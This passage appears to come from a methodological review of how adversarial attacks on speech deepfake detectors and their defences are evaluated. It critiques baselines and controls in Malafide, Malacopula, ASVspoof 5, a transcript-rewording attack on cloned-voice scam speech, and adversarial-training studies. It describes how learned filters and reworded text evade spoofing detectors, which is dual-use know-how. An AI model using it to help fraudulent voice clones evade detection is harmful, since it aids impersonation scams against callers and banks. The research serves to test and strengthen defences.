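The 2019 detector's low EERs on ASVspoof 5 are more surprising, because on the leaderboard AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019 has an EER of 35.5% on the same collection. The choice of real speech probably accounts for most of the gap. For the 2019 detector, Selitskiy and colleagues always used real recordings from ASVspoof 2019, even when the fakes came from ASVspoof 5. The detector may therefore have separated the two collections by their recording conditions instead of separating real speech from fake.

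Codecs could make this especially easy. Kurnaz and colleagues note that ASVspoof 5 applies various codecs to both its real and its spoofed speech. Within that dataset, codec traces therefore do little to distinguish fake recordings from real ones. When the real speech comes from ASVspoof 2019 instead, those traces appear only in the fakes. A detector that treated every compressed recording as suspicious would then get an excellent EER in this evaluation but reject real callers on compressed phone lines.

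The leaderboard result pools all 16 kinds of fake in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, while Selitskiy and colleagues tested 15 of them separately, but neither difference can explain the gap. When the real speech is the same, a pooled EER can't exceed the highest EER for any single kind. At the threshold that gives the most difficult kind its EER, every other kind passes at that rate or less, so the pool does too. For the 15 kinds tested, the limit would be 1.9%. The sixteenth would have to make up about a third of the fakes to raise the pooled EER to 35.5%, even if it always passed.

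The paper doesn't name the real recordings used to test the ASVspoof 5 detector. If they came from ASVspoof 5, the test compared the older studio fakes with real speech recorded under more varied conditions, which could have inflated the EERs of up to 78% on unaltered fakes. If they came from ASVspoof 2019, the mismatch affects the newer fakes instead. Either choice could considerably change the size of the attack's effect, but not its direction, as long as the same real recordings were used before and after the attack, because then only the fakes' scores could have changed.

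The tables also disagree on a figure for the newer fakes. For the ASVspoof 5 detector, the summary table gives an EER of 57.9% for A18, described as the strongest attack in ASVspoof 5. (This is a different A18, since the two datasets number their fakes separately.) The full table gives 51.9% for A18 and 57.9% for A19, which suggests that one number ended up in the wrong row. The error makes little difference to the comparison with the older fakes.

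### A baseline that already contains the attack

In another experiment, the missing clean reference makes the attack look weaker. Selitskiy and colleagues report that applying their method to all the ASVspoof 2019 fakes raised the 2019 detector's pooled EER by only about five points, from 11.2% to 16.4%.

The 11.2% can't be a clean baseline, because the 13 generators in this experiment each have an EER of 2.6% or lower, and the pooled figure can't exceed the highest of them. The "before" set probably included the converted real recordings that had an EER of 29.7% on their own, since the preceding results describe a version of ASVspoof 2019 extended with them.

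Liu and colleagues measured a clean EER of 0.83% for their copy of AASIST on the original test set. An EER of 16.4% is nearly 16 points higher, an increase about three times the reported effect. Some of that increase may come from the converted recordings if they are also in the "after" set, so measuring the effect of altering the original fakes would require leaving those recordings out of both sets.

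## Comparing attacked recordings with matched controls

Selitskiy and colleagues' optimal-transport study lacked a third, control version of each recording, processed in the same way as the attacked version but without the part meant to fool the detector.

### Three versions of each recording

Let e_U be a detector's error on the untouched recordings, e_P its error on the processed ones and e_A its error on the attacked ones. The total effect of the attack then splits in two:

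e_A − e_U = (e_P − e_U) + (e_A − e_P)

The difference e_P − e_U measures the effect of the processing, and e_A − e_P measures the added effect of the adversarial part. In the laboratory's example of 100 fakes, e_U was 40%, e_P was 55% and e_A was 70%. If the detector never caught a fake that it had missed at an earlier stage, the whole attack flipped 30 of the 60 fakes that the detector had originally caught (50%), and the adversarial part flipped 15 of the 45 that the detector still caught after the processing (33%).

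Processing can also hide an attack's effect. Suppose the detector misses 40 of the untouched fakes. Rebuilding them makes them easier to detect, so it misses only 20, and the computed change then raises the number back to 40. A comparison with the untouched fakes would show no effect, although the adversarial part added 20 errors. Rebuilding can also weaken the computed change. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) note that attacks on features such as spectrograms become much less of a threat once the attacker has to turn the features back into a waveform.

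### Choosing the processed version

For an attack that adds a computed change to a recording, the usual control is random noise of the same size, but size can be measured in several ways. For FGSM, the closest match changes every input value by the full budget ε, with a random sign for each. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε also stays within the budget, but has on average only a third of the energy of the FGSM change. If it did less damage than FGSM, the lower energy might be the reason. Noise can also match the attack's energy but occupy different frequencies.

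The number of attempts matters too. An attack that tries a thousand changes and keeps the best one will probably beat a single draw of noise, even if its search is no better than chance. A fairer control would draw noise a thousand times and keep the best result.

The control for an attack that filters the recording should be a random filter with the same energy. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) uses this kind of match when comparing ways to train a detector. For an attack that ends with a vocoder, the evaluator can run the unaltered features through the same vocoder. If the attack also compresses or resamples the audio, the evaluator should process the untouched fakes the same way, using the same codec and bitrate or the same resampling.

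The evaluator can also apply the same filter to real speech. If a detector rejects every filtered recording, real or fake, it is responding to the filter and may not be detecting anything about the fakes themselves. An attacker has no reason to filter real speech, but echoing rooms and poor phone lines can have similar effects. Panariello and colleagues heard reverberation in speech processed with their longer filters, and a detector that treated reverberation as a sign of fakery would reject some real callers.

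### Filters aimed at different detectors

The attack in *Malafide* is a filter, a list of coefficients for mixing each sample of a waveform with its neighbours. The attacker learns one filter for each voice generator by adjusting the coefficients to raise a detector's scores, and can then apply it to any recording from that generator. Panariello and colleagues learned their filters on half of the fake recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set and tested them on the other half, so no filter was tested on the recordings used to tune it.

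They attacked AASIST, RawNet2 and a detector that uses wav2vec 2.0, with filters of seven lengths from 65 to 4,097 coefficients. They also tried each filter on the two detectors it wasn't aimed at. These are the EERs for filters with 1,025 coefficients (in per cent):

| Detector tested | No filter | Filter aimed at AASIST | Filter aimed at RawNet2 | Filter aimed at wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
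| AASIST | 0.71 | 12.71 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| RawNet2 | 3.29 | 15.81 | 21.91 | 10.54 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 12.30 |

None of these conditions uses a random filter, but a filter aimed at one detector can serve as a rough control when testing another. It applies the same kind of processing as the filter aimed at the second detector and was learned in the same way.

In this control, filters aimed at the wav2vec 2.0 detector lowered AASIST's EER at all seven filter lengths, to between 0.04% and 0.23%. Panariello and colleagues call the transfer attack wholly unsuccessful, but by EER it also made the fakes easier to detect. Filtering alone therefore can't easily explain why AASIST's EER rose to 12.71% when the filter was aimed at AASIST itself. The wav2vec 2.0 detector behaves similarly at the same filter length, although some shorter filters aimed at the other detectors raised its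 EER, to 3.6% at most.

The RawNet2 results are harder to interpret because every filter raised its EER, whichever detector the filter targeted. The attacks may transfer to RawNet2, or it may handle filtered speech poorly in general. A longer filter aimed at AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to 23.9%, while no filter aimed at RawNet2 itself raised it above 22.0%, which suggests the second explanation. But AASIST's encoder is based on RawNet2, so the two detectors may share weaknesses.

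A random filter would help settle this, and training already starts with one. Each filter initially has a middle coefficient of 1, with the others drawn uniformly from between −√(3/L) and √(3/L), where L is the filter's length. These other coefficients have a variance of 1/L, so together they carry about as much energy as the middle one. The untrained filter must therefore distort speech considerably. Panariello and colleagues report no results for it, but running the same fakes through it would show how much error comes from unoptimised distortion. The filter's energy may have changed during training, so a stricter control would also match the energy of the trained filter.

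### The ASVspoof 5 pairs

ASVspoof 5 includes four pairs of sets of fake speech. In each pair, one set comes straight from a voice generator and the other has also been filtered. A18 is speech from the text-to-speech system A17, passed through a Malafide filter aimed at AASIST. The other three pairs use Malacopula filters, which are designed to fool speaker verification (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024, *Malacopula*). The attacker learns a separate filter for each combination of target speaker and voice generator, adjusting it until a speaker verification model scores the fake as closer to the target's real voice. The filter can also process powers of the waveform, such as its square and cube, which creates frequencies that the original lacked.

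Since nobody optimised Malacopula against a spoofing detector, these three pairs show what heavy filtering does to a detector when the filter has another aim. Wang and colleagues report results for the two baseline detectors, both trained on ASVspoof 5 (EERs in per cent, unfiltered → filtered):

| Pair | Filter | RawNet2, all files | AASIST, all files | AASIST, no codec | AASIST, with codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
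| A17 → A18 | Malafide | 22.6 → 57.6 | 16.4 → 50.0 | 8.3 → 52.2 | 19.2 → 49.1 |
| A22 → A31 | Malacopula | 24.5 → 33.2 | 17.6 → 27.5 | 8.1 → 24.1 | 20.8 → 28.6 |
| A25 → A32 | Malacopula | 29.8 → 29.8 | 21.0 → 19.5 | 9.8 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 20.5 |
| A26 → A27 | Malacopula | 42.0 → 38.9 | 31.4 → 27.6 | 20.0 → 22.9 | 35.2 → 29.2 |

Malafide raised AASIST's EER by 34 points across all files. Because both sets of fakes are tested against the same real speech, the threshold that let through 16.4% of A17 must let through at least 50.0% of A18. RawNet2's EER rose by 35 points, although the filter was aimed at AASIST. Selitskiy and colleagues' copy of AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 5, shows much the same pattern. Its EER was higher for A18 (51.9%) than for A17 (11.4%), but lower for A27 (24.1%) than for A26 (27.4%).

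Malacopula changed AASIST's EER by between −4 and +10 points, which suggests that heavy filtering alone doesn't explain the 34-point change under Malafide. The comparison is only approximate, because the two filters work differently and were applied to different fakes, and Wang and colleagues didn't match the filters' energies.

A30 provides a closer comparison because it consists of A18 recordings that have also been through a Malacopula filter, so A18 is its matched original. The extra filter lowered AASIST's EER from 50.0% to 42.9% and RawNet2's from 57.6% to 42.3%. A reader who compared A30 only with the unfiltered A17 would see AASIST's EER rise by 26 points and might credit some of that rise to Malacopula, even though the filter made the attack less effective.

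The recordings in each pair share a generator, but they may not match individually. Before releasing the data, the organisers cut each recording at random points to a random length between 4 and 10 seconds, so a filtered fake and its original may contain different stretches of speech. This should have little effect on an EER over thousands of recordings, but anyone counting flipped decisions would first need to check that the two excerpts correspond.

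The filters were also fixed in advance, so the filtered fakes are a transfer attack on any detector other than the one the filters targeted. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), written by the makers of a commercial detector, claims that the detector has an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 and catches at least 99.9% of the fakes in each of 15 of the 16 kinds, including those with either filter. If so, these filters have almost no effect on it. That wouldn't show how well the detector works against a filter learned against it, and the wav2vec 2.0 results above suggest that the effect of such a filter can be very different.

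### When codecs change the answer

Wang and colleagues conclude that Malacopula alone generally fails to raise detectors' EERs, with A31 the only exception. This is true when all files are pooled, but on recordings without a codec, Malacopula raised the EERs of both AASIST and RawNet2 in all three pairs. The increase for RawNet2 was 2 to 14 points.

The conclusions differ because codecs hurt detection of unfiltered fakes more than filtered ones. They raised AASIST's EER from 20.0% to 35.2% on A26 (unfiltered), but only from 22.9% to 29.2% on A27 (filtered). Perhaps compression removes subtle traces of the voice generator but leaves the coarser distortion from the filter. Because the effects differ, an evaluator can't measure the codec's effect on one set of fakes and subtract it from the results for the other.

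Mismatched codec conditions could reverse the filter's apparent effect. If an evaluator compared compressed A26 recordings with uncompressed A27 recordings, the filter would seem to lower AASIST's EER by 12 points. With the opposite mismatch, it would seem to raise the EER by 9 points. In matched comparisons, the EER rises by 3 points when both sets are uncompressed and falls by 6 when both are compressed.

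To allow a more exact comparison, the organisers made 12 versions of a fifth of the evaluation recordings, one uncompressed and one for each of 11 compression conditions. They gave each remaining recording a single randomly chosen condition. Researchers can compare the uncompressed and compressed versions of each recording in the first group. The published averages for compressed speech also include the other recordings, so they mix the effect of compression with differences between recordings.

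In Todisco and colleagues' own tests on ASVspoof 2019, AASIST became better at detecting the fakes after Malacopula filtering for 11 of the 13 voice generators, and only slightly worse for the other two. On uncompressed ASVspoof 5 speech, it became worse in all three pairs. The training data may explain the different results, or the difference between studio recordings and speech recorded at home.

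Another possible cause is volume. Malacopula's last step scales every recording to a peak amplitude of exactly 1. Wang and colleagues identify peak amplitude as a shortcut that can help a detector recognise fakes for reasons unrelated to the voice, and they rescaled all ASVspoof 5 evaluation recordings to remove it. Todisco and colleagues don't mention rescaling the real speech or the unfiltered fakes, so AASIST might have used the difference in volume to spot filtered fakes in the older data. Scaling the unfiltered fakes in the same way would test this.

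### Filtered fakes without an unfiltered twin

The other two filtered sets, A20 and A23, have no unfiltered counterparts in the evaluation data. Their generators, A12 and A09, appear only in the development set, which has different speakers and no codecs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless compare the filtered fakes with their development-set originals. They find that Malafide raised AASIST's EER from 7.1% for A09 to 32.8% for A23, but that A20 is an exception, with an EER of 33.7% compared with 78.9% for A12.

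On uncompressed speech alone, A23 has an EER of 30.0% and A20 has one of 30.7%, so codecs explain little of either change. The speakers and real recordings still differ, but results for other generators suggest that this has little effect. A21 and A22 in the evaluation set are close variants of A09 and A10 in the development set, and A26 is a variant of A16. Without codecs, AASIST's EERs for the two generators in each pair differ by less than one point. The rise for A23 therefore probably comes from the filter.

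The fall for A20 is stranger, since the attacker optimised the filter to raise AASIST's scores. A20 applies the filter to fakes from A12, which joins short pieces of a real speaker's recordings, and AASIST rated most of A12's output as more genuine than real speech. The filter may have damaged whatever earned those high ratings, but this is harder to judge because the evaluation set has no unfiltered A12 fakes.

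The lack of a matched control also affects a claim about speaker verification. Wang and colleagues report that Malafide fooled speaker verification in one case, although it isn't meant to. The verification system's EER rose from 17.0% for A09 to 27.1% for A23. But most of A23 was compressed, while A09 was not. On uncompressed speech, A23 has a verification EER of 13.3%, lower than A09's, so the apparent exception seems to come from the codecs.

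A list of the most difficult fakes can be misleading for the same reason. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a newer system that combines verification and detection, and lists the kinds of fake it handles worst. The list includes six of the seven filtered sets, but also A19, an unfiltered set made by joining pieces of real recordings. The filtered set A20 comes from the same type of generator, so it might have been on the list even without the filter.

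### Whether the attacked speech still serves its purpose

A recording of pure noise might get past a spoofing detector, but it wouldn't fool a bank's speaker verification system or a human listener. An evaluation that checks only the detector would still count it as a success. Evaluations therefore need to measure separately whether the fake can still fool its targets after the attack, and that measurement needs its own baseline.

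Panariello and colleagues found that shorter Malafide filters preserve the speech better and that longer ones eventually distort it so much that it no longer fools speaker verification. They don't give the length at which this happens. Among the lengths they tried, 257 coefficients produced the highest average error when a detector and speaker verification worked together, and they report results for the combined systems only at this length.

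At that length, a filter aimed at AASIST raised AASIST's EER from 0.7% to 9.7%, and the EER of AASIST combined with speaker verification from 1.2% to 11.2%. A filter aimed at the wav2vec 2.0 detector raised that detector's EER from 1.0% to 6.8%, but raised the combined system's EER only from 1.46% to 1.57%. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling the wav2vec 2.0 detector takes more distortion, which spoils the imitation of the target's voice. They caution that the combined EERs depend on the mix of fakes and ordinary impostors in the test.

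The ASVspoof 5 pairs allow the same check for longer filters with 513 or 1,025 coefficients. The table uses uncompressed speech. Verification EER measures how well the fakes pass for the target speaker, and quality EER measures how well an automatic predictor of speech quality could separate them from real speech on its own. The last column is the lowest detection cost of a system that combines AASIST with speaker verification.

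| Pair | Filter | Verification EER (%) | Quality EER (%) | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17 → A18 | Malafide | 37.4 → 22.0 | 23.0 → 1.5 | 0.85 → 0.53 |
| A22 → A31 | Malacopula | 13.7 → 28.4 | 13.3 → 0.6 | 0.33 → 0.68 |
| A25 → A32 | Malacopula | 3.5 → 17.0 | 1.7 → 0.03 | 0.08 → 0.41 |
| A26 → A27 | Malacopula | 6.0 → 23.4 | 6.8 → 0.06 | 0.14 → 0.57 |

The verification system had an EER of 2.2% against ordinary impostors, so it still accepts the A18 fakes far more often than impostors speaking in their own voices, though less often than the unfiltered A17 fakes. On balance, the Malafide filter helped the defender in this test, because it lowered the cost of the combined system even though it raised AASIST's EER by 44 points. For A26, Malacopula hardly affected detection but quadrupled the cost of the combined system. An evaluation of the detector alone would have ranked the two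 attacks in the wrong order for a bank that uses both checks.

(I use the uncompressed figures because the verification results for all files are odd. For each of the seven filtered sets, the EER for all files is higher than both the EER without codecs and the EER with them. This can happen when different conditions need different thresholds, but the unfiltered sets show little of it.)

Separate error rates for a detector and a speaker verification system don't show how many fakes pass both. If the detector accepts 50 of 100 attacked fakes and speaker verification accepts 22, anywhere from 0 to 22 may pass both. To find the number, an evaluator needs both results for each recording.

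Judging by the quality figures, neither filter seems subtle. AASIST could barely separate A18 from real speech, but the quality predictor did so with an error of 1.5%. With codecs, its error on A18 was 11.2%, still far below AASIST's 49.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't recruit listeners for this test, but after listening casually they describe the filtered speech as comparatively poor. They suggest combining quality estimates with detection. An attacker who knew about such a defence could try to evade both, which these filters weren't optimised to do.

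### Changing the words instead of the audio

In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors by changing the words in synthetic speech. Their method finds the words that most affect the detector's score and tries replacements with similar meanings. It generates new speech for each replacement and keeps the changes that make the detector rate the speech as more genuine. They tested it on 1,439 transcripts with three open detectors, and on smaller samples with two commercial ones.

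The clean baseline is the detector's accuracy on speech generated from the original transcripts. The attack's success rate is a flip rate, the share of fakes caught at baseline that the detector misses once the transcript is reworded. For a cloned male voice, the detector CLAD caught 93.2% of the original fakes and 7.9% of the reworded ones, a flip rate of about 92%. Across the voices and open detectors, average flip rates ranged from 0% to 92%.

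Nguyen and colleagues do not report a control that regenerates the speech with unchanged wording. Some voice generators produce a slightly different recording each time, even from the same text. The procedure scores the original speech once but makes about 60 queries per transcript on average, so the reworded version has many more chances to pass. If every new recording of an unchanged sentence had a 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in 60 would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. Generating each original sentence as many times as the attack generated reworded versions, and keeping the most genuine-sounding result, would show how much the wording adds. This control would be unnecessary for a generator that always produces the same audio from the same text.

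Their preliminary test comes closest to a control. They replaced one randomly chosen word in each transcript with a synonym and generated the speech again, which made a wav2vec 2.0 version of AASIST misclassify up to 5.7% of samples. The test doesn't search for a substitution that works, so the result suggests that most of the large flip rates come from trying many versions. It can't separate the effect of the new word from the effect of generating a new recording, because both changed together.

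The baselines also need care. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the open detectors to each synthetic voice until their accuracy exceeded 90%, so accuracy was high before the attack. For the voice generator Kokoro, the wav2vec 2.0 detector caught 90% to 95% of the original fakes, but its EER against real speech was 32.7%. If both figures come from the same version of the detector, it must have rejected at least 32.7% of real speech at the threshold used to catch those fakes. Rewording raised the EER to 42.9%, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy suggests. One commercial detector resisted nearly every attack but recognised only 28% of real speech in a separate test, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of its robustness to this bias towards labelling speech as fake.

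One baseline is probably an error. Four attack runs use the same detector and the same American male voice, and the original speech should be the same too, but clean accuracy is 99.8% in three of them and 34.0% in the fourth. The fourth run has a flip rate of 100%, and leaving it out lowers the average flip rate for this voice from 56.6% to 42.2%.

The equivalent of processing real speech would be to have people read the altered transcripts aloud. If the detector also rated these recordings as more genuine than readings of the original transcripts, the wording would be affecting its scores. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this, and list the lack of experiments on wrongly rejected speech as a limitation.

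They also did not test whether listeners would find the altered sentences suspicious. The software accepted a replacement only if it was the same part of speech and the whole text stayed similar in meaning according to a language model. In their re-creation of a scam that used a cloned celebrity voice, these rules allowed "I'm in the hospital" to become "I'm in the convalescent" and kidney cancer to become liver cancer. The change of cancer would probably not bother a victim hearing the story for the first time, but "I'm in the convalescent" might well make her hang up.

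## Baselines needed when a defence is tested

The detectors discussed so far had not been modified to make them more robust. Testing a defence means comparing a model that has the defence with one that doesn't, and the defence can change performance on ordinary inputs as well as on attacked ones. Adversarial training, the most common defence, adds attacked inputs to the training data. Other defences filter or rebuild each input before it reaches the classifier.

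### Four numbers

An evaluator needs the error of the undefended and the defended model, each with and without the attack. Suppose an undefended detector catches 95 of 100 fakes without the attack and 57 with it, while the defended version catches 60 and 36. The defended detector catches fewer fakes in both conditions, and the attack makes each detector miss 40% of the fakes it had caught (the flip rate). The defended detector loses 24 catches and the undefended one 38, but only because the defended one caught fewer to begin with. Comparing these losses alone would make the defence seem to prevent over a third of the damage.

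Something similar happened to Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*. They fine-tuned a small detector called LCNN on a mixture of attacked and untouched recordings, then tested it with three kinds of attack at three strengths each. They prepared the attacks on LCNN itself and on two other detectors, SpecRNet and RawNet3. These are LCNN's average EERs in per cent:

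| Condition | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Attacks prepared on LCNN | 78.7 | 12.5 |
| Attacks prepared on SpecRNet | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Attacks prepared on RawNet3 | 5.7 | 9.6 |

The training clearly helped against attacks prepared on LCNN. Against those prepared on RawNet3, the rise over the clean EER shrank from 3.4 points to 0.7, but the detector made more errors than before because its clean EER had almost quadrupled. One RawNet3 attack had practically no effect on the original detector, whose EER stayed at 2.3%, but after training the EER under that attack was 9.0%. Kawa and colleagues call the new clean EER satisfactory and say that robustness is possible without a significant loss of ordinary performance. That claim is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table.

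### The accuracy cost in image classification

RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers trained to resist attacks, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). It lists each model's accuracy with and without an attack, but gives neither figure for an undefended model.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added the clean accuracy of ordinary models for all 186 robust classifiers on the leaderboard. He defines the clean-accuracy gap as

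Δ = a − r

where a is the robust model's accuracy on unaltered images and r is the accuracy of an ordinary reference model. A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate. For r he used several references, including the best and the median ordinary model on public leaderboards, the best model available by the year the robust one appeared, and an ordinary model with the same architecture.

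The robust models fall into four groups by dataset and attack budget. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value, while an ℓ₂ budget limits the overall size of the change. The table gives average gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | All, against best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against best | All, against same architecture |
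|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −5.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 | −7.7 | −5.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −21.2 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −13.1 | −8.5 |

Even the ten most robust models in each group therefore trail the best ordinary model by 6 to 21 points on average.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If a defence loses c points on unaltered inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the attacked share of inputs exceeds c/(c + g). The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget has an accuracy of 93.6% without an attack and 75.3% with one, and the best ordinary model has 99.5% without one. If the attack fooled the ordinary model every time, the robust model would make fewer errors once more than about 7% of images were attacked. (This treats all errors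 as equally costly.)

### Which ordinary model to compare with

The best ordinary model is the right reference for someone deciding what to deploy, because they could deploy it instead. But it may have a better architecture or more training data than the defended model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. To measure how much the defence reduces performance, an evaluator needs an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data.

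The choice of baseline can reverse the result. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ₂ budget has a clean accuracy of 95.5%, which is 4.0 points below the best ordinary model but 0.2 points above the one Bunzel matched it with. He found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the robust model's network, WideResNet-70-16, so he substituted WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer layers and is half as wide. Of his 184 architecture matches, 94 use a substitute of some kind.

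One of the stand-ins seems to be a mistake. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the matched accuracy is 95.3%, exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Using that figure would reduce this model's gap from 20 points to about 6. The average CIFAR-100 gap falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points when only exact matches count, so the same mistake may have affected other models.

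VanillaBench also can't show the gap between models with equal training data. It has a separate set of references for ordinary models trained without extra data, but the best accuracy in that set equals the best overall on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the best accuracy in the set is 91.0%, from CoCa, which was pretrained on huge outside image collections. The leaderboards' labels for extra data are probably wrong, and Bunzel himself warns that they may be imperfect.

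Researchers testing a spoofing detector can usually train an undefended copy themselves instead of using a stand-in. They should tune it as carefully as the defended version. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* shows how much this can matter. The defence trains a detector on speech passed through filters that the training procedure keeps updating to fool it. Under a Malafide attack on fakes from unfamiliar generators, the standard detector had an EER of 47.4% and a defended one had 31.7%.

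Those figures come from choosing which saved version of each detector to keep in the usual way, by its results on familiar generators. Choosing by results on unfamiliar generators, including results under a short attack, cut the attacked EER to 18.3% for the standard detector and 19.5% for the defended one, which eliminated the defence's 16-point advantage. The standard detector also had about half the clean EER, 5.1% compared with 10.5%. The comparison covers only three training runs, and selection and testing used different speakers and generators from the same collection, so the benefit of this selection method may be smaller on other data.

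### Adversarial training for spoofing detectors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, were among the first to defend spoofing detectors. They trained two, SENet and a VGG-like network, and attacked both with PGD. All four accuracies are available for each detector (in per cent):

| Detector | Clean, before training | Attacked, before | Clean, after training | Attacked, after |
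|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 99.97 | 48.32 | 99.75 | 92.40 |
| VGG-like | 99.99 | 37.06 | 99.99 | 98.60 |

The defence seems to reduce accuracy very little, but the test was easy because Wu and colleagues used the ASVspoof 2019 development set, whose fakes come from the same generators as the training data. About 90% of that set is fake, so a detector that labelled every recording fake would be about 90% accurate. SENet's 92.4% accuracy under attack is only slightly better, and without separate error rates for real and fake speech, a reader can't tell how much real speech it still recognised.

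Wu and colleagues also tried smoothing the spectrum, which needs no retraining. A median filter raised SENet's accuracy on attacked recordings from 48% to 82%, but they give no accuracy for smoothed recordings without an attack, so we don't know how much smoothing lowers accuracy on those. The loss may be substantial for some filters, since a Gaussian filter reduced the adversarially trained SENet's accuracy on attacked recordings from 92.4% to 83.7%.

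In 2025, Uddin and colleagues retrained two raw-audio detectors (R1 and R5) and two spectrogram detectors (S3 and S4) on attacked recordings. They report an average EER of 28% for the raw-audio pair afterwards and 18% for the spectrogram pair, and say that both remain worse than the clean baseline. But their clean averages, 30% and 19%, cover six detectors of each kind. Against those averages, the retrained detectors would seem to do better under attack than undefended ones do without it. The averages for the same detectors support their conclusion (EERs in per cent, over five datasets):

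| Detectors | Clean, before training | Attacked, before | Attacked, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six raw-audio | 30 | 52 | – |
| R1 and R5 | 25 | 39 | 28 |
| All six spectrogram | 19 | unreliable | – |
| S3 and S4 | 17 | unreliable | 18 |

Mixing the groups would also exaggerate the benefit. The retrained pair's EER is 24 points lower than that of all six raw-audio detectors under attack, but only 11 points lower than that of R1 and R5 before retraining. This assumes that the figures after retraining give equal weight to all eight attacks, which the paper doesn't specify. The results for the spectrogram detectors under attack contain too many apparent errors for a similar calculation.

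The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For S3 and S4, the clean EER before training was about 7% on CodecFake and 6% on WaveFake. After training, the EER under attack was 1% on CodecFake but 28% on WaveFake. CodecFake was in the training data and WaveFake was not, so the defence may not carry over to unfamiliar recordings. Uddin and colleagues don't report clean results for the retrained detectors, so it is unclear how much of the 28% is due to the attacks.

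### When a known baseline comes out wrong

Evaluators often include an older defence for comparison. It also serves as a check on the evaluation, because other researchers have already measured its performance. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) re-examined Sabre, a defence that filters each input before classifying it. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, had claimed it was three times as robust as the previous best defence.

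Diallo and Patras compared their defence, Sabre, with adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At the attack budget they used, adversarial training normally keeps accuracy at about 90% under attack, but their paper reported about 30%. This made Sabre's improvement look much larger. They replied that they had trained the comparison model against a weaker, 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. That might explain the low figure, but it would also mean that they compared Sabre with a weakened baseline.

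The low baseline cast doubt on the evaluation but didn't prove that Sabre failed. Other comparisons pointed to a problem with the attacks on Sabre. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.6% without an attack and 95.7% under PGD. Diallo and Patras attributed the increase to Sabre filtering noisier inputs more strongly. But an attacker who can leave inputs unchanged should never raise the model's accuracy, so the attack wasn't finding the changes that would fool it. They also reported 92.7% accuracy at a budget large enough to turn any image solid grey, where no classifier should beat guessing.

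The cause was a line of evaluation code that gave the attack a poor estimate of Sabre's gradient instead of the real one. Once Carlini removed it and ran the attack for longer, Sabre's accuracy fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each of them. One version rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white. His attack succeeded 21% of the time against it, whereas earlier research had found a 13% success rate against rounding alone. The full defence was therefore less robust than rounding alone, which a control with only rounding would have revealed.

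### Attacks adapted to the defence

Sabre's evaluation suffered from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker even though changes to the input can still fool the model. Standard attacks then fail, so the defence looks strong. Carlini and colleagues therefore call tests against attacks not designed for the defence "necessary but not sufficient".

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. Diallo and Patras took the term to mean running several standard attacks and keeping the best result for each input, which doesn't meet this definition.

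An evaluation may be too weak even when developers try to adapt the attack to their defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly challenges this with a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence. Across 24 defences, the tool did clearly better than AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on ten and about as well or better on the rest. Software can evidently do some of the work, but beating AutoAttack doesn't show that the tool finds everything a skilled attacker would.

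An adapted attack can change which defence looks best. The defence in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) lightly rebuilds each recording with a generative model and measures how far the detector's score moves. If the score moves a lot, the defence rebuilds the recording more strongly before classifying it. Kayhan and Yan rank defences by the sum of the clean EER and the attacked EER. Under standard attacks on AASIST, this sum was 5.6% for their defence and 9.6% for rounding the waveform's values. When they adapted the attack to each defence, the sum was 25% for theirs and 20% for rounding, which put rounding ahead. The adapted test had only 120 fakes, so the five-point difference could be chance, but the rise from 5.6% to 25% is far too large to be. On RawGAT-ST, their defence kept its lead, at 14.2% compared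 with 15.8% for the best of the simpler methods.

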